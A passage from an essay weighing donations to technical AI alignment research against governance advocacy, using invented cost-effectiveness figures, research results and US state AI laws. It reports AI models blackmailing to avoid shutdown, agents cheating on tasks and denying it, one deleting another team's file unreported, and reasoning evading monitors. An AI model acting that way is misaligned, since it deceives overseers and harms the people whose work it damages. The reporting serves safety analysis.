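When h is close to zero, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.91 points to the chance of success, while raising a by one point adds 0.3. A campaign for a ban therefore needs to raise h only a third as much as a campaign for adoption raises a to have the same effect. In the tied example, suppose the $1 million for advocacy also raises h by a tenth as much as it raises a. This adds 91 chances in a million to the original 300, before allowing for backfire. After that allowance, advocacy adds 156 chances in a million, compared with 120 for research.

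The effect is much larger for someone pessimistic about research. If s is 0.05, a point on h is worth about twenty times as much as a point on a, so the case for advocacy depends almost entirely on whether a halt is achievable.

Many supporters of a pause want a more temporary one. Vinding writes in *Thoughts on AI pause* that the main motive is to let safety work and governance catch up with AI's capabilities. The model should treat such a pause as a way to raise s. It also makes research funding more valuable, because someone has to do the research during the extra time.

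### What other funders do in response

A gift can also change what other people give. Suppose a large funder would have given a research group $800,000 if the donor hadn't given it $1 million. The gift then adds only $200,000 to the group's budget, and the figure for research falls from 120 chances in a million to 24. Advocacy, at 156, is then more than six times as good. If the large funder would instead have covered 80% of a gift to the advocacy group, the figure for advocacy falls to 31, and research, at 120, is almost four times as good.

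That calculation assumes the funder spends its savings on something of no value to the donor. If the funder moves the $800,000 to an equally good research group, the donor has lost nothing. A donor who shares a funder's priorities can therefore worry much less about displacing its money than one who gives because they disagree with those priorities.

Large funders have thought about this problem from their own side. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies for Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation:

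| The large funder's policy | What a small donor's $1 adds to the charity |
|---|---|
| "Funging": wait, then fill whatever gap remains | $0, as long as the funder would have filled the whole gap |
| "Matching": give $1 for every $1 from others | $2 |
| "Splitting": commit to a fixed share of the gap in advance | $1 |

GiveWell chose splitting that year. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for all of the most valuable opportunities and half of the next tier, so that other donors still had a reason to give. The approach changed in 2016, so the table shows the possibilities but doesn't show how Coefficient Giving treats AI safety groups today.

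*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that when a funder splits a charity's funding gap with other donors, their gifts can still reduce what the funder gives later. Suppose the funder pays half of the gap every year, and any unfilled part carries over. A donor who gives $20,000 this year makes next year's gap $20,000 smaller, so the funder gives $10,000 less next year.

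Donors can also end up waiting for each other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a donor who told GiveWell in 2014 about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a global health charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, and the donor wanted it to raise more. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million. If GiveWell had taken full account of the gift, it would have steered other money away and SCI would have raised only $6.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, so by disclosing the gift, the donor reduced its effect on SCI's total by about half. The other $500,000 could go to other charities, which is a loss only to someone who thinks those charities are a worse use of the money than SCI.

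Companies' reactions can also reduce what a donation achieves. A developer has commercial reasons to pay for research that makes its products more reliable, so a donor who funds that research may save the company money and change little else. If industry lobbying cancels half of what an advocacy campaign achieves, the estimated effect of one more dollar given to the campaign also halves.

### Which input matters most

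The table below starts from the tie, before adding a halt or another funder, and changes one input at a time. A result above 1 means advocacy does more good per dollar. The ranges are invented, like everything else in the example.

| Input, with its value at the tie | Worst case for advocacy | Best case for advocacy | Advocacy's value ÷ research's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that techniques exist (0.3) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.33 to 2 |
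| Chance that developers use them (0.3) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Yearly spending on advocacy ($100 million) | $300 million | $50 million | 0.33 to 2 |
| Chance that advocacy backfires (30%) | 60% | 10% | −0.5 to 2 |
| Effect on the chance of a halt (none) | none | same as the effect on a | 1 to 4 |
| Money displaced by the gift (none) | 80% of the advocacy gift | 80% of the research gift | 0.2 to 5 |
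| Tractability of research relative to advocacy (4 times) | 10 times | one tenth | 0.4 to 40 |

Relative tractability changes the answer most, by a factor of 100. Displaced money changes it by a factor of 25. Spending on advocacy, the easiest input to look up, changes it by only a factor of 6.

The range for tractability may even be too narrow. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance. A problem ten times easier would almost certainly be solved if resources doubled once. Most problems should fall between these two, so the tractability of any two could differ by a factor of 100 in either direction, while the table allows for a factor of only ten. Problems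 that nobody has any idea how to solve can be even less tractable.

Backfire has a smaller range but is the only input that can make a gift worse than nothing. According to a comment under the same essay, Luke Muehlhauser, a long-standing grantmaker in AI governance, thinks almost all the interventions he examines in the field are as likely to do net harm as net good. If the harms and benefits are also of similar size, a randomly chosen intervention has an expected value of about zero, however short of funding the field is. A donor would then need a good reason to think a particular campaign was better than most.

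Changing one number at a time can mislead, because beliefs come in groups. *ITN 201*, a 2025 essay on mistakes in this kind of estimate, recommends asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction. Two invented donors show how much this matters:

- One thinks alignment is extremely hard. This donor sets s at 0.05 and thinks research is a fifth as tractable as advocacy, but keeps the modest chance of achieving a halt. For $1 million, advocacy adds 59 chances in a million and research adds 6.
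- The other thinks developers will probably use good techniques without being forced, and that politics is hard to influence. This donor sets a at 0.6, makes advocacy a fifth as tractable as research, raises the chance of backfire to 40% and ignores a halt. Research adds 60 chances in a million and advocacy adds 12.

Both donors use the same spending figures, yet one favors advocacy by a factor of ten and the other favors research by a factor of five. They disagree about how AI and politics work, so better data on grants wouldn't settle the question.

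### Why low funding is weak evidence

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that diminishing returns within each area don't guarantee that the less funded area is the better choice, because areas can have very different return curves. If well-informed grantmakers had already moved money around until the last dollar did equal good everywhere, a new donor would gain nothing by choosing the less funded area. With s and a equal, an area with a tenth of the money would then be a tenth as tractable.

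The reason for the neglect is therefore more informative than the neglect itself. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that low funding is a good sign only if its cause has nothing to do with whether the work matters or can succeed. The legal limits on charities' lobbying, for example, keep money away from good and bad campaigns alike, so a shortage they cause is encouraging. A shortage is discouraging if funders stayed away because earlier campaigns failed or because they couldn't find anyone competent to run one.

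Some areas also look less well funded than they are. *ITN 201* warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when adding up its funding. A donor might credit advocacy with every law that makes AI developers more careful, but count only the budgets of groups that call themselves AI safety organisations. Unions and child-safety campaigners want some of the same laws. If these other groups spend $200 million on those laws, total spending rises from $100 million to $300 million, and the original tenfold lead falls to 3.3. A donor who leaves companies' own safety teams out of the research total makes the same mistake.

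Yearly totals can also mislead because Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns everything a field has received so far. Current spending is a workable substitute when two fields have grown at similar rates. But if one field suddenly received much more money in the past year, that year's total can make it look more thoroughly explored than it is.

### One recipient or several

A small donor usually does better to give to one area than to split the gift, even though success needs both techniques and adoption. A gift of $10,000 raises a $100 million advocacy budget by 0.01%, and lowers the value of the next dollar there by about the same proportion. If advocacy was 30% better than research before the gift, it is still about 30% better afterwards, so the second $10,000 should go to advocacy too. Landsburg (1997) used this reasoning in *Giving your all* to argue that donors whose gifts are small relative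 to a cause should choose only one.

*The one charity theorem* accounts for uncertainty about which charity is best and still advises donors to make a good guess and give everything to the charity they pick. Investors spread their money because a large loss would hurt them, but Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that this kind of caution is out of place when other people bear the consequences. A donor who splits a gift to feel safer lowers the expected benefit to those people. Snowden finds the best reasons for giving to several charities more persuasive for large grantmaking institutions than for typical individuals.

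If advocacy is 30% ahead, the model puts the threshold for a "large" donor at roughly $30 million. That is about how much a donor could add to advocacy's $100 million before the next dollar did as much good in research. The exact figure is slightly lower because more advocacy spending also makes research more valuable. Up to that point, a donor does the most good by giving only to advocacy, and any money beyond it is best split between the two. If the two areas started exactly tied, a very large funder would add about $10 to research for every $1 to advocacy, which keeps spending in the same proportion.

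A small donor can still have reasons to change recipients over time, and *Philanthropic diversification* lists new evidence as one of them. Someone who prefers advocacy this year might switch to research next year if a large backer fills advocacy's funding gap.

Donors acting alone face a harder choice when a project needs a minimum amount of money to succeed. Broi imagines two donors who can each fund an ordinary project or a campaign that succeeds only if both pay for it. If both fund the ordinary project, they do 1 unit of good in total, and if both fund the campaign, they do 2. If they choose differently, the campaign fails and the total is 0.6. Each should therefore support the campaign only if the other is likely to do so too. A donor facing a similar choice in practice can ask whether the rest of the money is committed, or pledge a sum that the campaign receives only once it is.

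## Testing the case for technical alignment research

Tractability changed the answer more than any other input in the worked example. For research, it means the extent to which more money can raise the chance that good safety techniques exist. Research published in 2026 gives some evidence on this, though companies funded much of it themselves.

### The case for research

Developers can only comply with a safety law if somebody knows how to build the safeguards it requires. A government could order them to prove that a new model will never take catastrophic action on its own, but none could do so today. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concede in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's auditing methods can't yet rule out such action even for Claude Opus 4.5, which did very well on most of the company's tests. Until research produces better methods, the order would amount to a ban on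 new models. Some campaigners want a ban, but a government that wants to allow advanced AI under safe conditions has to know what those conditions are.

Research also gives lawmakers something to act on. In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", and that the results should be visceral enough to reach people who had never thought about the risk. Advocates therefore depend on researchers to run such experiments. But a scenario chosen for its effect on an audience doesn't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

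Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, and each can adopt a technique without waiting for legislation. No law required Anthropic to use the training methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it has applied them to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The newest argument is that research can use far more money than before, because AI systems can do part of the work. An alignment group used to grow only as fast as it could hire and train people. Since late 2025, AI agents have become good enough at coding to run experiments, and more recently they have begun to produce new mathematics. A group can now get more research done by buying more computing. The main test of this argument is Resolution, a new nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller group. Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million,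 and wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if the approach works.

Resolution says that Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant consists of $108 million up front and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. Even spread over three years and 80 people, the full grant comes to about $670,000 per person per year, more than twice what GovAI spent per employee in 2025. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms and expects to spend heavily on computing.

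Resolution thinks most safety work at AI companies is reactive, because researchers find bad behaviour and train it away without knowing when the fix will fail. It wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. One of its approaches is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. Its theorists hope to prove that, with enough training time and data, methods like this lead to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. The proofs will rest on assumptions that real neural networks don't strictly meet, so experiments have to check them. Having both proofs and experiments also helps when AI agents automate the research, because agents produce many plausible but wrong results and each method is a separate way to catch them.

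*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI labour can do alignment research. AI agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving its score on publicly available safety tests. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the results.

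However, these problems all had an objective score. Anthropic adds that such tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in the real world, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training. Most of Resolution's problems are harder to score, because a researcher has to judge which theorems and experiments are worth attempting. Its founders think the best people still do this better than AI does, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time. Their argument justifies a large experiment, but they haven't yet shown that a billion dollars can be spent well on research.

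### What recent research has produced

The blackmail experiment led to one of the clearest successes. Kutasov and colleagues traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the test the model acted as an agent that could send emails and use other tools. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three kinds of staged test, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

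The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, cut the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasons for refusing, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling this data lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, did equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

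The advice training matters because its effect carried over to situations unlike those in the examples. Training directly on staged temptations improved the score on that test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but leaves most of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this direct training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. A donor therefore has reason to be wary of a group whose main result is a better score on the test its model was trained for.

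Success of this kind isn't typical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) comes from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Seven months after the advice result, it reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* already showed signs of this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues chose to describe techniques that had worked surprisingly well.

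Some existing safeguards are also getting weaker. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some research funding therefore goes to replacing methods that used to work.

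FAR.AI provides the clearest case of an outside group changing a developer's product. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval checks whether a model will try to talk users into harmful beliefs. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

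This account comes from a funder that gave FAR.AI's team $500,000 for further tests, so the funder has a stake in the work looking successful. The result also concerns misuse, since the model was doing what somebody had asked. It is only weak evidence about whether a model would manipulate people for aims of its own. But philanthropy pays for most of FAR.AI's work, the change was large, and it happened without a new law.

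### Do safety techniques spread between companies?

A technique that stays inside one company protects only that company's users. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that gives some idea of how much developers differ. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy a check without doing the task properly. The test gives agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. The test items are private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

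| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven best of the 20 models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The four models that anyone can download cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. If every developer used the same effective techniques, the scores should be much closer together, so the other developers are probably missing at least some of the leaders' techniques. Google shows signs of progress. Its Gemini 4 models all cheated in less than 20% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line.

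The scores don't show why the developers differ. xAI may not know how to stop its agents from cheating, or it may know and have other priorities. More research, or more publication of existing research, would help in the first case, and pressure from customers or regulators would help in the second. The scores also can't show whether other companies have copied the advice training, because Kutasov and colleagues don't believe it would stop a model from learning to cheat. To measure how far a technique has spread, somebody would have to test each company's models from before and after the technique was published and find out which companies had used it.

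Small differences in score mean little, since Faisal gives a range of uncertainty from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks.

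A low score doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Agents may also behave worse in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

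Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Publicly available tests of this kind would let outsiders check a company's claims.

Safety practices on manipulation also haven't spread across developers. Founders Pledge reported in 2026 that Google was the only major developer to track persuasion as a formal capability in its published safety framework. FAR.AI's finding appears to have changed practice at one company much more than at the others.

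### What companies will pay for themselves

Much of this evidence also supports the objection that developers would do the research anyway. Anthropic paid for the advice training and ran the fellowship behind the automated researchers. Its reasons are partly commercial, since customers don't want agents that cheat or delete other people's files. Lindsey says Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic has to investigate such incidents whether or not a donor helps.

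Even research that began as basic science can attract commercial interest. One example is interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

Resolution replies that company research covers too little ground. It believes that most safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them based on experiments alone. Reed, who interviewed Resolution's head, Geoffrey Irving, describes the leading companies' safety plans as broadly similar. If those plans share a mistaken assumption, they could all fail at once. Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he knows such teams first-hand, but he now also has an organisation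 to promote.

The companies' announcements partly support the case for technical alignment research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to help within 18 months. Both teams may be right about where they can do most good, but their decisions leave fewer company researchers working on the longer-term questions.

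Independence is another reason to pay for research outside the companies, since a company has little incentive to fund a study that might show it should stop training its next model. Resolution expects to look for obstacles as well as solutions, and says "it is easier to be loud from the outside" if it finds only obstacles.

| Work | A developer's reason to pay | What an outside donor can add |
|---|---|---|
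| Stopping agents from cheating on customers' tasks | Strong, since customers notice | Little, unless the methods reach other developers |
| Investigating a company's own incidents | Strong, since the company needs an explanation | A second opinion, if the company gives access |
| Comparing developers' models in public | Weak, since some of them will look bad | Results that no developer controls |
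| Repeating one company's result on other companies' models | Weak, since competitors gain | Evidence on whether a technique works generally |
| Proving that a training method is safe, or that it can't be | Weak, since the work is slow and may be unwelcome | Much of the funding |

The division isn't permanent. After FAR.AI exposed the problem with manipulation, Google began running its own tests, so funding similar tests of Gemini may now add less. Outside groups can also be less independent than they look. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI's funders include the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

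Limited access to models restricts what researchers outside the AI companies can do. Resolution warns that companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that lack strong security, or may not be free to share them at all. A small group working on older or downloadable models may find that a technique works on those and never learn whether it works on the newest ones.

### What the large funders leave

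Even if a donor accepts all of this, large funders may have already paid for the best work, as they have with Resolution. A $10,000 gift would add less than 0.01% to Resolution's grant, and its founders say a shortage of experienced researchers is a bottleneck to using new funding. More money from small donors wouldn't solve that shortage, and recruiting may even make it worse for other groups.

Resolution also argues that it should be large, because a single organisation can share the cost of security and computing, and researchers in one building exchange ideas faster. If superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that compare notes only every six months will get very few chances to build on one another's work. A small donor who finds this convincing has less reason to support a three-person research group.

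But the large funders don't cover everything. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Founders Pledge found a technical project that needed only $63,000 in the first half of 2026. A coalition of 400 members had designed a common format for recording test results, and the US government's AI testing centre then adopted it. The grant pays for a public dashboard for comparing results. At present, the same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody records the test conditions.

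Resolution also has a small budget for grants to other research groups and for shared infrastructure. Some projects a small donor might find could therefore soon have a much richer funder that understands the field better. Before giving, the donor can ask the project whether it has applied to Resolution.

### Research that speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more powerful or more profitable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique and credits Irving with an important early role in establishing it. The technique also made language models far more useful as products. Similarly, agents that cheat less are safer, but companies will also trust them with more work.

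If developers would have found these methods anyway, as people often reply, funding them does less harm but also less good. When a method would otherwise have appeared a year later, the donor's gift brings forward both its protection and its commercial advantage by a year, so the donor can't count the first and ignore the second. The case for funding it depends on how much safety the method adds compared with how much it speeds up AI development.

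That ratio varies a lot. A test that reveals manipulation gives a developer little help in building a stronger model. Tools for automating research are more worrying. Anthropic released the code behind its automated alignment researchers so that others could align their own models, but a developer might replace the safety tests with tests of ability and use similar agents to make a model more capable. The largest companies probably have better tools already, which limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it. Resolution says it will avoid large training runs and review its work for dual use before publishing. These precautions are sensible, but the review will depend on the judgement of people who want to publish.

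The worry is greatest for research with obvious commercial value, which is also the research companies are most likely to fund. A donor who leaves that research to companies avoids some of both problems.

### Disagreement and delay

Researchers disagree about which lines of work deserve money. While the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were moving away from trying to understand whole networks, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reached nearly the opposite view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks store unrelated ideas in a tangle. Almost no individual units in the last layer of an early image model had a clear meaning, but with ordinary design improvements since then, at least 99% of the units in that layer do. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the field spent years on complicated untangling methods that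 weren't needed.

People also disagree about how much today's results reveal about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned, but explained why they were still very worried about later ones.

Such disagreement is a reason for the field to fund several approaches, which is why Resolution intends to run a portfolio. It admits it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. For a small donor, the disagreement mainly lowers confidence in any one choice.

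Time may be the more serious problem. Irving, who heads Resolution, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed. Resolution will reach its planned size at about the time Irving expects the danger to arrive. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Irving says that the right time to slow AI development is now. Irving also thinks that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. If the head of the largest new alignment organisation wants more time, funding efforts to slow AI development may be a better use of a donor's money than funding technical research.

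Some research is fast enough to matter even on that schedule. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six months after the models that had prompted its work on blackmail, and had changed its safety training by then. Automation might shorten the process further. Slower research can still be useful if governments or companies delay development, and evidence that alignment is harder than developers assume could help bring about a delay. But a five-year project that can help only by producing a finished method is a poor choice for a donor who shares Irving's forecast.

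### When an outside gift adds something

An outside donation helps most when it funds work that AI developers have little reason to fund, or whose results are worth more when no developer controls them. The research group should also be able to make good use of more money. A group that has the researchers it needs but lacks computing time might qualify, but more money is unlikely to help one that already has a large grant and can't find senior researchers. There should be a believable way for the results to reach someone who can use them, such as a developer that has agreed to examine them, before the donor expects it to be too late. Donors would do better not to fund work that would mainly help companies build stronger models.

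Suppose a donor has $20,000 and an independent group offers to repeat the advice training on downloadable models from three other developers. Kutasov and colleagues say that other companies' models may respond differently, and they call for this kind of replication. The original training set was small, and Chen and colleagues showed that a half-hour run on one chip can be enough to test a training method, so $20,000 could plausibly cover the work. No developer has much reason to pay for it, and a failed replication would be nearly as informative as a successful one. The donor would still want to know what the group will do without funding, and whether anyone at the three developers has agreed to read the results.

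## Testing the case for governance and advocacy

A law could require developers to act on a failed replication, which they can otherwise ignore. Donors can help pass such a law by funding policy work, lobbying or electoral work.

Policy research and government capacity give officials tools such as a draft rule or a test that a regulator can run on a new model. The money is wasted if officials lack the power or will to use them. Lobbying and public campaigns try to create that will, whether to pass a good bill or to block a bad one. Election spending changes who holds office, but it can also influence politicians who were certain to win anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds* explains that members of Congress in safe seats still want donations because they can pass the money to colleagues and ask for their support in return when they seek leadership positions.

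### Why rules might do more than goodwill

Suppose two developers would each delay a model by three months for extra testing if the other did the same. A developer that delays alone loses customers, so neither delays. A law requiring both to run the tests removes that disadvantage. It also applies to developers that have shown little interest in safety, such as those whose agents cheated in about half or more of Gray Swan's runs.

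Voluntary promises are unreliable for the same reason. Dickens points out that companies that failed to meet a requirement in their own safety policies have sometimes just edited the policy. One of the report's suggestions is therefore a law that makes such policies binding.

Dickens argues for advocacy because plenty of ideas like this exist and too few people are trying to get them adopted. Jason Green-Lowe estimated from LinkedIn profiles that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. Even fewer people write bills. A legislator who cares about AI risk may never draft a law but might well sponsor a finished one, and an advocacy group can hire a specialist law firm to do most of the drafting. The report's two main recommendations on misalignment are therefore to write legislation and to talk to policymakers about extinction risk.

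Dickens also argued in the 2025 report that the politics could improve. AI regulation was popular with the public but unpopular in Congress and the Trump administration, and Dickens saw a good chance that the 2026 elections would produce a friendlier Congress. The Democrats won both houses in those elections.

Dickens is open about the report's limits. Dickens wrote it in three months, spent an hour on some topics, and has no background in policy. The claim that research gets far more money than advocacy was an impression rather than a count. Dickens also chose not to work out which policies are best. In a later essay, *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens calls campaigning for a global ban on unsafe AI "a bad plan" that is less bad than the others, and admits to having no strong argument for that ranking. A donor should treat the recommendation as the judgement of a well-read generalist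 and check it against what advocates have achieved.

### Five grants for government capacity

The European Union's AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the means to test models for manipulation, one of the risks its rules cover. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, and most of the money went towards filling that gap.

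| Recipient | Grant | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Manipulation tests for a consortium serving the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination between about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on measuring manipulation, also for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions |
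| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results |

The FAR.AI and Apart grants make up 60% of the $1.16 million. A regulator without a test can't tell whether a company is complying, and if the test arrives a year late, the company goes a year without scrutiny. That makes the gift's timing unusually valuable. But the donor pays only for the first step. The AI Office still has to adopt the test, find a model that fails it and make the developer fix the problem. Founders Pledge described the grants before the powers took effect, so it gives reasons for them but no results.

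The British grant is meant to protect an existing body, the UK's AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge believes that political support for the institute has weakened. Keeping it open should cost far less than rebuilding it, so $100,000 is a reasonable bet if the threat is real. The recipient had already placed stories in *The Times* and the *Financial Times*, though press coverage doesn't show that it can influence a minister's budget decision.

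Future Matters works to reduce wasted effort among advocates. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of organisations worked out their own responses, and some publicly contradicted one another. The grant comes to about $2,300 per member organisation, so it could pay for itself by saving each one roughly a week of one employee's time. Closer coordination also has a risk, because 130 groups that agree on a mistaken message will do more harm than one.

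A donor in December 2026 is too late for the August deadline, but other regulators will soon be in the AI Office's position because several American states have passed their own laws.

### From SB 1047 to audits in Illinois

The first big attempt at a state law was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the campaign group Encode were among the bill's official sponsors, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the weakened bill, but Governor Gavin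 Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

Dickens took the veto as a sign that a win was close. A bill did pass soon after, but it required less than the vetoed one. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report focused mainly on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach and left out the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final version dropped them. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

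SB 53 goes part of the way towards Dickens's idea of binding safety policies. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a bill that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to remove the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and bring the text much closer to California's law.

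| Bill | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Reasonable care, ability to shut models down, outside audits |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
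| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York details. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

These laws require companies to disclose their precautions, but none of the three forbids a company to release a dangerous model. A donor who thinks misalignment could kill everyone may find that too little to show for three years of lobbying. However, although the 2024 veto blocked a requirement for outside audits, such a requirement became law within two years. It also creates work for donors to fund, because by 2028 Illinois will need auditors who know what to look for.

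Encode worked on both SB 53 and RAISE. An event notice about its work calls its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, a central figure behind SB 53, the California law. That is probably fair, but Wiener, the academics, Anthropic and the other sponsors also contributed.

### What happened to the candidates

Because of RAISE, the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, made Bores's run for Congress in New York's 12th District its main fight. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had predicted this, on the grounds that defeating a well-known author of safety legislation would discourage other politicians from taking up the subject.

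| Candidate | Race | Outside money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democratic primary for Congress, New York | About $15 million for, more than $8.1 million against | Lost |
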